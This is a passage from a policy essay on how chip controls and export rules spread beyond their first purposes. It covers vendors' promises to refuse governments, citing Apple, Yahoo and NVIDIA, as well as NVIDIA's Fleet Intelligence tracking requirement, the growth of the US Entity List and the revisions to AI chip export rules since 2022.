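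Commercial motives can also lead a vendor to drop a control. Intel apparently gave up charging for dormant features, and NVIDIA removed the mining limiter once it no longer needed it. Being able to switch vendors easily protects customers better than a vendor's goodwill does, but NVIDIA's AI customers have fewer alternatives than Intel's server customers did.

A chip vendor might be tempted to use a mechanism built for a training cap for commercial ends. It could keep gaming cards out of data centres by setting a low limit on how many chips may connect at full speed. It could also use a check on the identity of neighbouring chips to reject a competitor's chips. A law could reduce the temptation by giving the signing key to a body that sells no chips, though a government with its own reasons to widen the rule might put pressure on that body.

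## Whether vendors' promises to refuse governments can be believed

NVIDIA would probably hold the signing key for its own chips, so the spread of a chip control would depend partly on how the company responded to a government that wanted more from it. NVIDIA declared in August 2025 that its chips had no off-switches and should not have them, and Apple promised in 2021 to refuse any demand to widen its photo scanner. If vendors stand by such statements under pressure, that is evidence against the barrier premise, which is that law, promises and design will not stop someone from redirecting a control.

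### When a promise is credible

A commitment is credible if whoever makes it will still have good reason to keep it when doing so becomes inconvenient. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made this idea central to the study of bargaining. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has reason to believe it will fight. Companies seldom go that far, but their promises still have some credibility if breaking them would be visible, damaging to the company, or impossible.

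Suppose a government threatens to shut a chip maker out of a $10 billion market unless it adds a hidden control, and customers elsewhere would cancel $30 billion of orders if they found out. If the change is certain to become public, giving in costs the company more than refusing. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, giving in costs $6 billion on average, so the company loses less by breaking its promise to refuse.

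Many countries let officials order a company to help with surveillance and forbid it to tell anyone, which makes customers less likely to find out if it complies. The company also gets no credit for resisting, because customers don't know that it did. A company that depends on one market or on export licences has more to lose by refusing, and a government that grants licences case by case may not need to issue an order at all.

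A vendor that says "we will not" is stating an intention, so the promise's value depends on what the vendor stands to lose by keeping or breaking it. "We cannot" is worth more if it is true, as when only the customer holds the key to encrypted data. But if a device runs signed firmware, "we cannot" may mean only that the vendor hasn't yet written the update that would let it comply. "The law forbids it" takes the choice away from the vendor. Germany's ban on seizing toll data binds the police as well as the operator, and parliament would have to vote publicly to repeal it. However, such a law applies only in the country that passed it. A vendor that says only that no law requires a control has promised nothing about what it will do if a law later requires one.

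### Apple and the FBI

In 2014 Apple told customers that its new iPhone software left the company technically unable to extract data from a locked phone for the police. The FBI tested that claim after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Agents had the husband's work phone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

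In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply special software for the phone. The software would switch off the phone's automatic erasure, remove the added delays between passcode guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. An Apple engineer estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

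So Apple had meant by "we cannot" that it had no such tool, and now it had to say that it would not build one. It fought the order publicly, and its lawyers argued that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law the government relied on, did not let a court make a company build one. A judge in Brooklyn accepted a similar argument in a drug case. In March the government dropped the California case because someone else had unlocked the phone.

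Apple's refusal held, but the conditions were favourable. The order was public, the law was unclear and no fine was accumulating. Because no higher court ruled, the case doesn't show what Apple would have done if it had lost.

### The scanner promise and China

In August 2021, when critics asked what Apple would do if a government wanted its phone scanner to look for other material, the company pointed to its past refusals. But Apple also says it obeys the law in the countries where it operates, even when it disagrees. If one of those countries had made wider scanning compulsory, Apple could not have both refused and obeyed the law.

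Apple has generally obeyed the Chinese government. It removed many VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. In 2018, to comply with a new Chinese law, it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government and began storing the encryption keys in China. Apple said it kept control of the keys, but the Chinese authorities no longer had to go through American courts to demand data. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads from the store after China's internet regulator cited national security. Greater China provided about 17% of Apple's sales that year, and Chinese factories assembled most of its iPhones, so refusing could have been extremely expensive.

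Apple might still have refused to widen the scanner's use, since searching customers' phones is different from removing an app. But China was an obvious place for the promise to fail, and Apple's record there gives little reason to rely on it. Apple never had to decide whether to keep the promise, because it cancelled the scanner. Cancelling it protected customers better than the promise did, because it left governments no scanner to redirect.

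### Britain's order on encrypted backups

Apple can truthfully say that it cannot hand over data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting introduced in December 2022. The setting encrypts iCloud backups, photos and notes with keys held only on the customer's own devices, so Apple has no readable copy to give the police. In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to maintain the ability to provide data. The notice reportedly covered customers worldwide. The Act forbids a company to reveal such a notice, and the public learned of this one from the *Washington Post* in February.

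Two weeks after that report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new customers in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would. Withdrawing the setting did not break that promise, but British customers lost the protection, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and hands over data when the law requires it.

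Apple appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep the bare details of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British customers' data. At the end of 2025 new British customers still could not use the setting. The Home Office does not confirm or deny such orders, so outsiders may not hear of later changes until a court, a leak or another government reveals them.

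Pressure from the US government probably did more to narrow the order than Apple's promise did. Foreign customers of an American chip maker could not expect the same help if the US government made the demand.

### Yahoo's secret defeat

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo, then one of the world's largest e-mail providers, to hand over communications of people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that the orders were unconstitutional. The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008.

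The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week until it complied. The fines would have totaled about $26 million over the first four weeks and $420 million over the next four. After twelve weeks the total would have been about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for the year. Yahoo gave in that May and lost its appeal in August.

For years, Yahoo's customers and anyone else judging the company by its public conduct would not have known that it had resisted. The appeal court published a censored ruling in January 2009 that did not name the company, and most of the papers stayed secret until September 2014.

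Yahoo received another secret order in 2015. The *New York Times* reported in October 2016 that Yahoo complied by adapting a system that already scanned incoming e-mail for spam and child abuse images to also search for a digital signature linked to a terrorist organisation. Yahoo called an earlier press report on the scanning misleading and said the system described in that report did not exist. If the *Times* was right, this was function creep in nearly the strict sense, because an existing filter gained a new purpose and customers had no way to notice.

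### What NVIDIA said in August 2025

NVIDIA is not publicly known to have received an order of this kind, but two governments were pressing the company when it made its statement. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to help track chips. Beijing had summoned NVIDIA the week before over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including location tracking. NVIDIA needed Chinese customers to believe that its chips held no hidden American controls, while American officials could decide which chips those customers could buy.

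NVIDIA said in a statement that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or spyware. It compared an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. But it accepted diagnostic and monitoring software if customers knew about it and consented. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* likened the statement to Apple's stand against the FBI.

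In its post, NVIDIA promised less than Apple had. It described its chips as they were and argued against changing them, but did not say it would refuse an order. The post's closing words, "never will be", refer to how people build trustworthy systems, not to what the company would do. NVIDIA also wrote that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, but it named no law that would stop Congress from requiring an off-switch.

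Congress was not considering a kill switch requirement when Nvidia objected to one. The bill that later became a candidate for inclusion in the defence act required only location checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Some policy experts opposed even those checks, partly because they expected more intrusive controls to follow.

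### From optional software to a requirement

Four months later, in December 2025, NVIDIA announced the monitoring software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers that sends readings on power, temperature, use and errors to an online dashboard. NVIDIA described the service as opt-in and said it could not change how a chip was set up or ran. The announcement presented the service as a way to keep chips working efficiently and did not mention smuggling.

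Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had already reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, which might help against smuggling. The software was of little use for that purpose while it remained optional. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part.

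In May 2026 NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence, including attestation, generally available to customers. NVIDIA also published the agent's source code so that customers could audit it.

The first reported condition was that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) dates to 6 November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partner status brings preferred access to scarce chips, which gives NVIDIA leverage. Use of the software otherwise remained voluntary, and it was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol.

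On 30 November, 24 days after that report, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neocloud providers outside the United States, which would have to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits (Business Today, *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*). NVIDIA said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026) and disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply (TechRadar, *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*).

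NVIDIA said it made the changes to combat smuggling and protect national security. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* reports that the changes followed pressure from Congress, which was about to question the chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how restricted chips had reached China.

No statute required this step, but NVIDIA's customers can't easily refuse it. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped it get approval for chips.

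This changed the software's purpose rather than closing a loophole. NVIDIA had offered it to keep customers' chips running well, and smuggling a chip doesn't stop it from running well. BIS auditors are also new users of the software's results. But the change was hardly imperceptible in Koops's sense, because NVIDIA announced the final requirement openly and the press had discussed the anti-smuggling use since December 2025. Still, in less than a year, an optional maintenance tool became a compulsory means of enforcing export rules for one group of customers.

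### How the software locates a chip

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location by timing messages between the chip's server and servers that NVIDIA runs. An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the estimates would be about as accurate as those from other internet services.

Whether that is accurate enough depends on the place. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even a signal travelling at the speed of light would take 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds therefore can't be in China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1 millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network delays could easily push a reply from a chip in Hanoi past that limit.

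The timing also proves little without attestation that the right chip is responding. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence supports this attestation on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A dishonest operator might therefore find it easier to misreport an H100 than a newer chip.

Even a perfect location reading would not show who was using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia. The software cannot disable a chip found in the wrong country, and it gets no reports from a server that is offline or has no agent installed. Missing reports could still prompt an inspection if NVIDIA knew which chips to expect. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many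 as one frontier developer may use for a single model.

### Whether NVIDIA could have tracked its chips earlier

When Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was campaigning for chip tracking, TechSpot reported that NVIDIA had once said it could not track its products after selling them. Foster told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae, that NVIDIA representatives had said in private technical discussions that they could of course comply with the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act. In March 2026, a trade association to which NVIDIA belongs publicly called those rules untested and potentially unworkable.

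The story depends on Foster's word. He said that the representatives never put anything in writing, NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill. But other evidence makes his account plausible. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA then developed them.

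On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the complexity of the supply chain made it "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where NVIDIA's chips ended up, as Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. His prepared testimony for the hearing presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. The two claims are compatible, because NVIDIA can't follow a chip through a chain of resellers but can get reports from a chip if its owner has to run the software. NVIDIA's inability to track its chips was therefore partly a result of not having required owners to run it.

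### Which statements still stand

| What NVIDIA said | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| It had no way to track chips after sale | Overtaken for chips that run the software, still largely true of others |
| Monitoring software was optional (December 2025) | Overtaken for non-US neoclouds, and reportedly for new partners in Southeast Asia |
| Monitoring was acceptable with the customer's knowledge and consent (August 2025) | Customers know, but for some, consent is now a condition of doing business with NVIDIA |
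| The software cannot alter the chips | Stands, and customers can inspect the agent's code |
| The chips contain no hardware tracking technology | Stands, since the location check is software, although it uses the chip's security features |
| The chips have no kill switches or backdoors | Stands, in that nobody has publicly shown one |

The requirement is consistent with the August 2025 statement, which opposed hidden or hardwired controls, because Fleet Intelligence is neither. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* mentions both the new requirement and the company's earlier statement that it does not install secret tracking devices. That statement also remains true, because this tracking is not secret.

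The last row of the table is also the hardest for outsiders to verify. Publishing the agent's code does not reveal what the chip's firmware can do, and NVIDIA could sign a new version at any time. If anyone found a hidden off-switch, it would ruin NVIDIA's sales in many countries, which is a good reason to believe the company hasn't built one.

That reasoning is much less reassuring about an open legal requirement. NVIDIA would lose less trust by obeying a law that applied to all American chip makers than by hiding a switch, and it has not promised to disobey such a law. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes a spokesperson as saying that American companies honour US laws "as they are". Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia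 CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*.

The Chip Security Act would not require a chip to shut down, but Foster wants a law that goes further. The plans he first described to Reuters included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae reports that he will propose operating licences for advanced chips next year, with each chip checking its licence before it connects. This is the warning sign Volokh describes, in which a supporter of the first step also wants a later one. If Congress passed such a law, NVIDIA would have to build the kind of control it has said its chips should not have, under its stated policy of full compliance.

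## The US Entity List from weapons proliferation to technology competition

American law already requires NVIDIA to turn away some customers by name. The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send specified US-controlled goods without a licence. It began in February 1997 with a single university. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,400 entities, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on such restrictions. Officials could keep finding new uses for the list without any change to equipment, because the legal test for adding a name became broad enough to fit almost any aim of American foreign policy.

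### What a listing does and who decides

Suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed organisation, often for everything the US export regulations cover, including ordinary goods that would otherwise need no licence. BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For some entries, it also adds a footnote that extends the requirement to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. A listing doesn't freeze the organisation's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

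The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. Commerce chairs it. The committee's procedures, in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, make it easier to add a name than to remove one. Any member can propose a change, and the committee must normally vote within 30 days. Adding a name takes a majority vote, while removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous one. If four departments vote and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting any proposal, a proposal to add a name would get at least three votes 82% of the time, but a proposal to remove one would get all four only 41% of the time.

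One department alone can't keep a name on the list for ever, because the others can take the dispute to two higher committees, which don't have to be unanimous, and finally to the President. A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it, but can't appeal within the Commerce Department if the committee refuses.

After a vote to add a name, BIS must publish the new entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The procedures set a deadline for voting but not for publishing.

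### How the legal test widened

The rule that created the list, in the Federal Register (1997), named only Ben Gurion University in Israel, and only for computers that could perform between 2,000 and 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. A single H100 is tens of thousands of times as fast. By October the list had eleven entries, mostly nuclear research centres, in Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. *The Entity List* (1997), a copy of the official notice kept by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the test for listing, which was that exports to the organisation had to pose an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. The test could cover almost any product, but only if the risk involved those weapons or missiles.

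The government later added a second ground, for organisations that the State Department had sanctioned under certain laws. BIS had used it only once by August 2008, when its *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) introduced a much broader test. The committee may now list a foreign organisation if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The rule gives five examples, including supporting terrorists and obstructing American checks on how a buyer uses exported goods, but other conduct can also qualify. An organisation can be listed without breaking any US law, and its conduct need not involve American goods.

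Some commenters on the draft found it too vague. One asked for clear criteria that would exempt companies obeying their own countries' laws. BIS replied that such an exemption would undermine the rule, and that nobody could describe in advance every action that might be contrary to American interests. BIS had a reasonable case for some flexibility, since the alternatives were improvised orders against individual buyers or restrictions on whole countries, which would affect far more people. But a test broad enough to cover every unforeseen threat also covers purposes that nobody has debated. BIS deleted a reference to human rights from one of the five examples to make the example clearer, but eleven years later it used the same test to justify listings over human rights.

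If Congress gave this test to an agency that issued operating licences for AI chips, the agency could refuse a licence to a company that had never come close to a training cap.

Congress wrote the list into statute in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarises the act as authorising a list of foreign persons who are "a threat to the national security and foreign policy" of the United States. The provision refers to a narrower passage about weapons, terrorism, dangerous military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the act names protecting human rights as a purpose of export controls and states that national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing.

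In July 2020 BIS listed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour. The company challenged the listing, arguing that the 2018 act did not allow listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. The act exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the company had to show that the government had plainly misread the statute, and it could not. BIS consulted the public before changing the rules in 2008, but the act lets it change them without doing so.

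### From Huawei to AI laboratories

BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the list in May 2019 for violating sanctions on Iran, according to The Wire China. Over the next year, BIS listed more than 100 related entities and then tried to stop Huawei from buying chips made abroad with American technology. That restriction was both a new sanction and a way to close a loophole. A week after the first listing, President Trump said Huawei might be part of a trade deal with China, which makes it hard to see the case as law enforcement alone.

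In October 2019 BIS added 28 organisations that it linked to abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, including SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition AI. According to The Wire China, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the first use of the list in response to human rights violations. Surveillance of a minority doesn't contribute to weapons proliferation, so the additions gave the list a new purpose rather than closing a loophole in its original purpose of 1997.

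BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, to the Entity List in December 2020, citing its alleged ties to the Chinese military and China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military industry. SMIC denied working for the military. BIS would presume denial only for licence applications covering items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, a label for the more advanced generations, and would consider other applications case by case. The listing restricted how advanced SMIC's products could become, which would hold back a military supplier and a commercial competitor alike.

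In November 2021, BIS listed NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells software for breaking into phones. BIS said that foreign governments had used NSO's products against journalists, activists and officials. The listing depended on the words "foreign policy interests". It had little to do with rivalry with China, since NSO came from a friendly country and competed with no strategic American industry.

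In March 2025, BIS added another 80 entities to the list, 54 of them Chinese, according to the law firm Fredrikson's *Additions to Entity List*. One stated aim was to restrict China's access to high-performance computing for military uses. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the additions included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large server and cloud company. The committee said the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy replied that it was a non-profit research institution and that the decision had no factual basis. BIS doesn't normally publish the evidence behind such findings, so outsiders can't tell which side is right.

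By official count, the Entity List had one Chinese entry in October 1997, covering a nuclear weapons academy and its institutes. BIS (2024) counted 218 Chinese entities in 2018 and 787 by the end of 2023. A law firm's review on Mondaq puts the number of Chinese individuals and entities above 1,000 by the end of 2025. Administrations of both parties added Chinese entities. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2024) counts 259 Chinese additions in Trump's first term and 412 under President Biden up to August 2024.

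Additions to the Entity List began rising before the main confrontation with China over technology. Harvard's Belfer Center counts 832 additions of all nationalities between 2010 and 2020, 420% more than in the previous decade, which implies about 160 in that decade. The timing is consistent with the 2008 test having made the list easier to expand, but doesn't prove it, because China's technology industry was also growing quickly.

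### Extending the list to subsidiaries

A listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 to stop this. The rule automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed parties' stakes are added together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed party and 20% by another. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the rule covers the third, although the listed company's effective share of it is only 30%.

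*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a CSIS analysis by Koren, cites an estimate of 20,000 affected companies in China alone. That is up to twenty times the number of Chinese names on the list, and the committee would not have voted on any of those companies. Exporters would also have to investigate who owned their customers, so the rule expands both the information the system collects and whom it affects.

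The rule is easy to defend under the loophole test when a subsidiary buys on its parent's behalf, but harder to defend when the subsidiary is in an unrelated business and has never passed anything to its parent. BIS could have limited the rule to companies that a listed party controls or buys through, but ownership is easier to check.

The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. The suspension followed Trump's meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The two governments extended their trade truce in September 2026, and on 9 November BIS continued the suspension until 10 January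 2027. BIS gave no policy reason and did not consider the public comments it had received on the rule. China also extended by two months its suspension of measures against American companies on its own blacklist, the unreliable entity list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

### Names the committee approved but nobody published

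New listings of Chinese companies also largely stopped. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said the committee had approved listing more than 100 companies in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the listings. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. When Reuters reported this, BIS had published no additions since October 2025.

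BIS added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the company's links to NVIDIA. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced NVIDIA chips to China, but denies wrongdoing. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had agreed for months that the company belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen".

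Megaspeed's entry lacked the footnote on foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former official, argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying NVIDIA chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because separate rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and the listing adds a presumption that license applications will be denied.

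### Industrial rivalry or one continuing purpose

One interpretation of the Entity List's history is that its purpose has drifted from stopping weapons programmes to holding back China's technology industry. Another is that the list still exists to keep American technology from dangerous militaries, and has expanded to cover civilian products as they acquired military uses.

The second reading has more support in the early record than critics tend to acknowledge. The first entry, in 1997, restricted a university's access to computers rather than bomb parts. In February 2015 BIS listed a Chinese defence university and three supercomputing centres because it believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons work. Someone who accepts both listings can accept restrictions on AI chips for military research without adopting a new purpose. The government mostly does not publish the evidence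 needed to judge whether each later company belonged in that sequence.

Supporters of the drift reading can point to the 2018 act's language about technological leadership, and to a listing test that doesn't require officials to separate military danger from commercial strength. China's foreign ministry calls the list a means to "unjustly suppress Chinese enterprises", though it would have reason to say this whether or not it were true. Neither reading explains the Xinjiang and NSO listings, where the government was pursuing human rights aims. Those two cases are the clearest evidence that the list expanded beyond its original purpose, although the expansion was too open to count as function creep in Koops's sense.

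Neither reading explains well why the names of DeepSeek and CXMT went unpublished. A government pursuing industrial rivalry would have wanted them on the list, and so would one concerned only with military risk. Holding them back to protect a trade truce suggests that the list had also become a bargaining tool. A defender could answer that rare earths go into weapons too, so the exchange may have served national security. That is plausible for the affiliates rule, but accepting it means accepting that a company's place on the list can depend on what its government offers in return.

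Some companies have left the list by changing their conduct, which supports the claim that listing depends on what companies do. BIS listed ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2016 for supplying Iran and removed it in March 2017 after it agreed to plead guilty. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment Egypt had used to monitor the web, in February 2024 and removed it that October, after it had withdrawn from dozens of countries.

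The removals of Indian organisations owe more to diplomacy. In November 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the US government listed many organisations in both countries. It removed 51 of the Indian ones in March 2000, according to *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. Three Indian nuclear organisations from the original 1997 list, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, stayed on until January 2025. By then India had become a US partner, though it still had nuclear weapons, and BIS removed the three organisations to make energy cooperation easier.

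## How US export rules on AI chips have widened and narrowed since 2022

The Entity List restricts individually named buyers. Since October 2022, BIS has also restricted AI chips based on how fast they calculate and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. These rules affect thousands of companies that no committee has voted on. Officials have rewritten them repeatedly, sometimes to cover more buyers and sometimes fewer. The chips themselves don't enforce the rules, so the rules provide little evidence about the cost premise, but they do show what the US government chose to restrict when it could and what made it stop.

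### Closing gaps from 2022 to 2024

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS wanted to keep China from acquiring items that could help modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But the rule covered civilian buyers as well as the military. Three weeks earlier, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The United States therefore wanted from the start to stay ahead of China as a whole, not only its military.

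NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly, so they stayed within the second limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped that limit and added one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its size, and a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs one if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 8, so it needs a licence. Without the density test, buyers could have avoided the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

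The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries, because BIS had seen Chinese organisations obtain chips through third countries. BIS said it would normally approve applications for most of the added countries. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo now needed a licence wherever it took delivery. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling some weaker chips.

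These changes added new targets and new data. They pass the test for closing a loophole, because a Chinese company can train the same model on many small chips instead of fewer large ones, or train it at a subsidiary abroad. But the purpose may have been broader than the military one. *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes preserving American leadership in AI as BIS's main concern.

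In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). These stacked chips sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without them, a fast AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data. BIS said it aimed to hinder China's own production of advanced chips with military uses, and Chinese firms needed this memory for chips they designed themselves. The rule closed a loophole if the controls were meant to deny China's military advanced computing from any source, but it extended them if they were meant only to keep American AI chips out of the military's hands. Almost any input to computing could serve military modernisation, so the aim of preventing it puts few limits on what BIS can control.

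### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries were largely exempt. Most others, including those in Switzerland, Poland and India, faced national quotas, with an allowance for small orders. The rule's stated aims were to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most capable AI systems in the United States and among its close allies.

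The rule did more than close a loophole, because it also covered buyers that do not help China's army, such as a Swiss university that buys chips and keeps them. It set how much AI computing each country could have, which was a new purpose, although BIS announced it openly.

The Diffusion Rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting some models' weights, the parameters set during training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own chips. The requirement covered weights that the developer had not published, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. This extended a rule about chips to trained models, using the same measure as a training cap. It restricted who could receive a model, but did not limit how large a model anyone could train or what the model could write.

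Neither part of the Diffusion Rule lasted. After foreign governments and industry protested, BIS under President Trump announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The weights control remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. The barrier in this case was political. The change of government and the number of countries the rule had offended both helped to end it.

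### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

The administration next loosened the rules on China itself. In August 2025 Trump confirmed that NVIDIA and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that in December he agreed to let NVIDIA sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect the 25% as a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to consider each application on its merits.

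The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and NVIDIA says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

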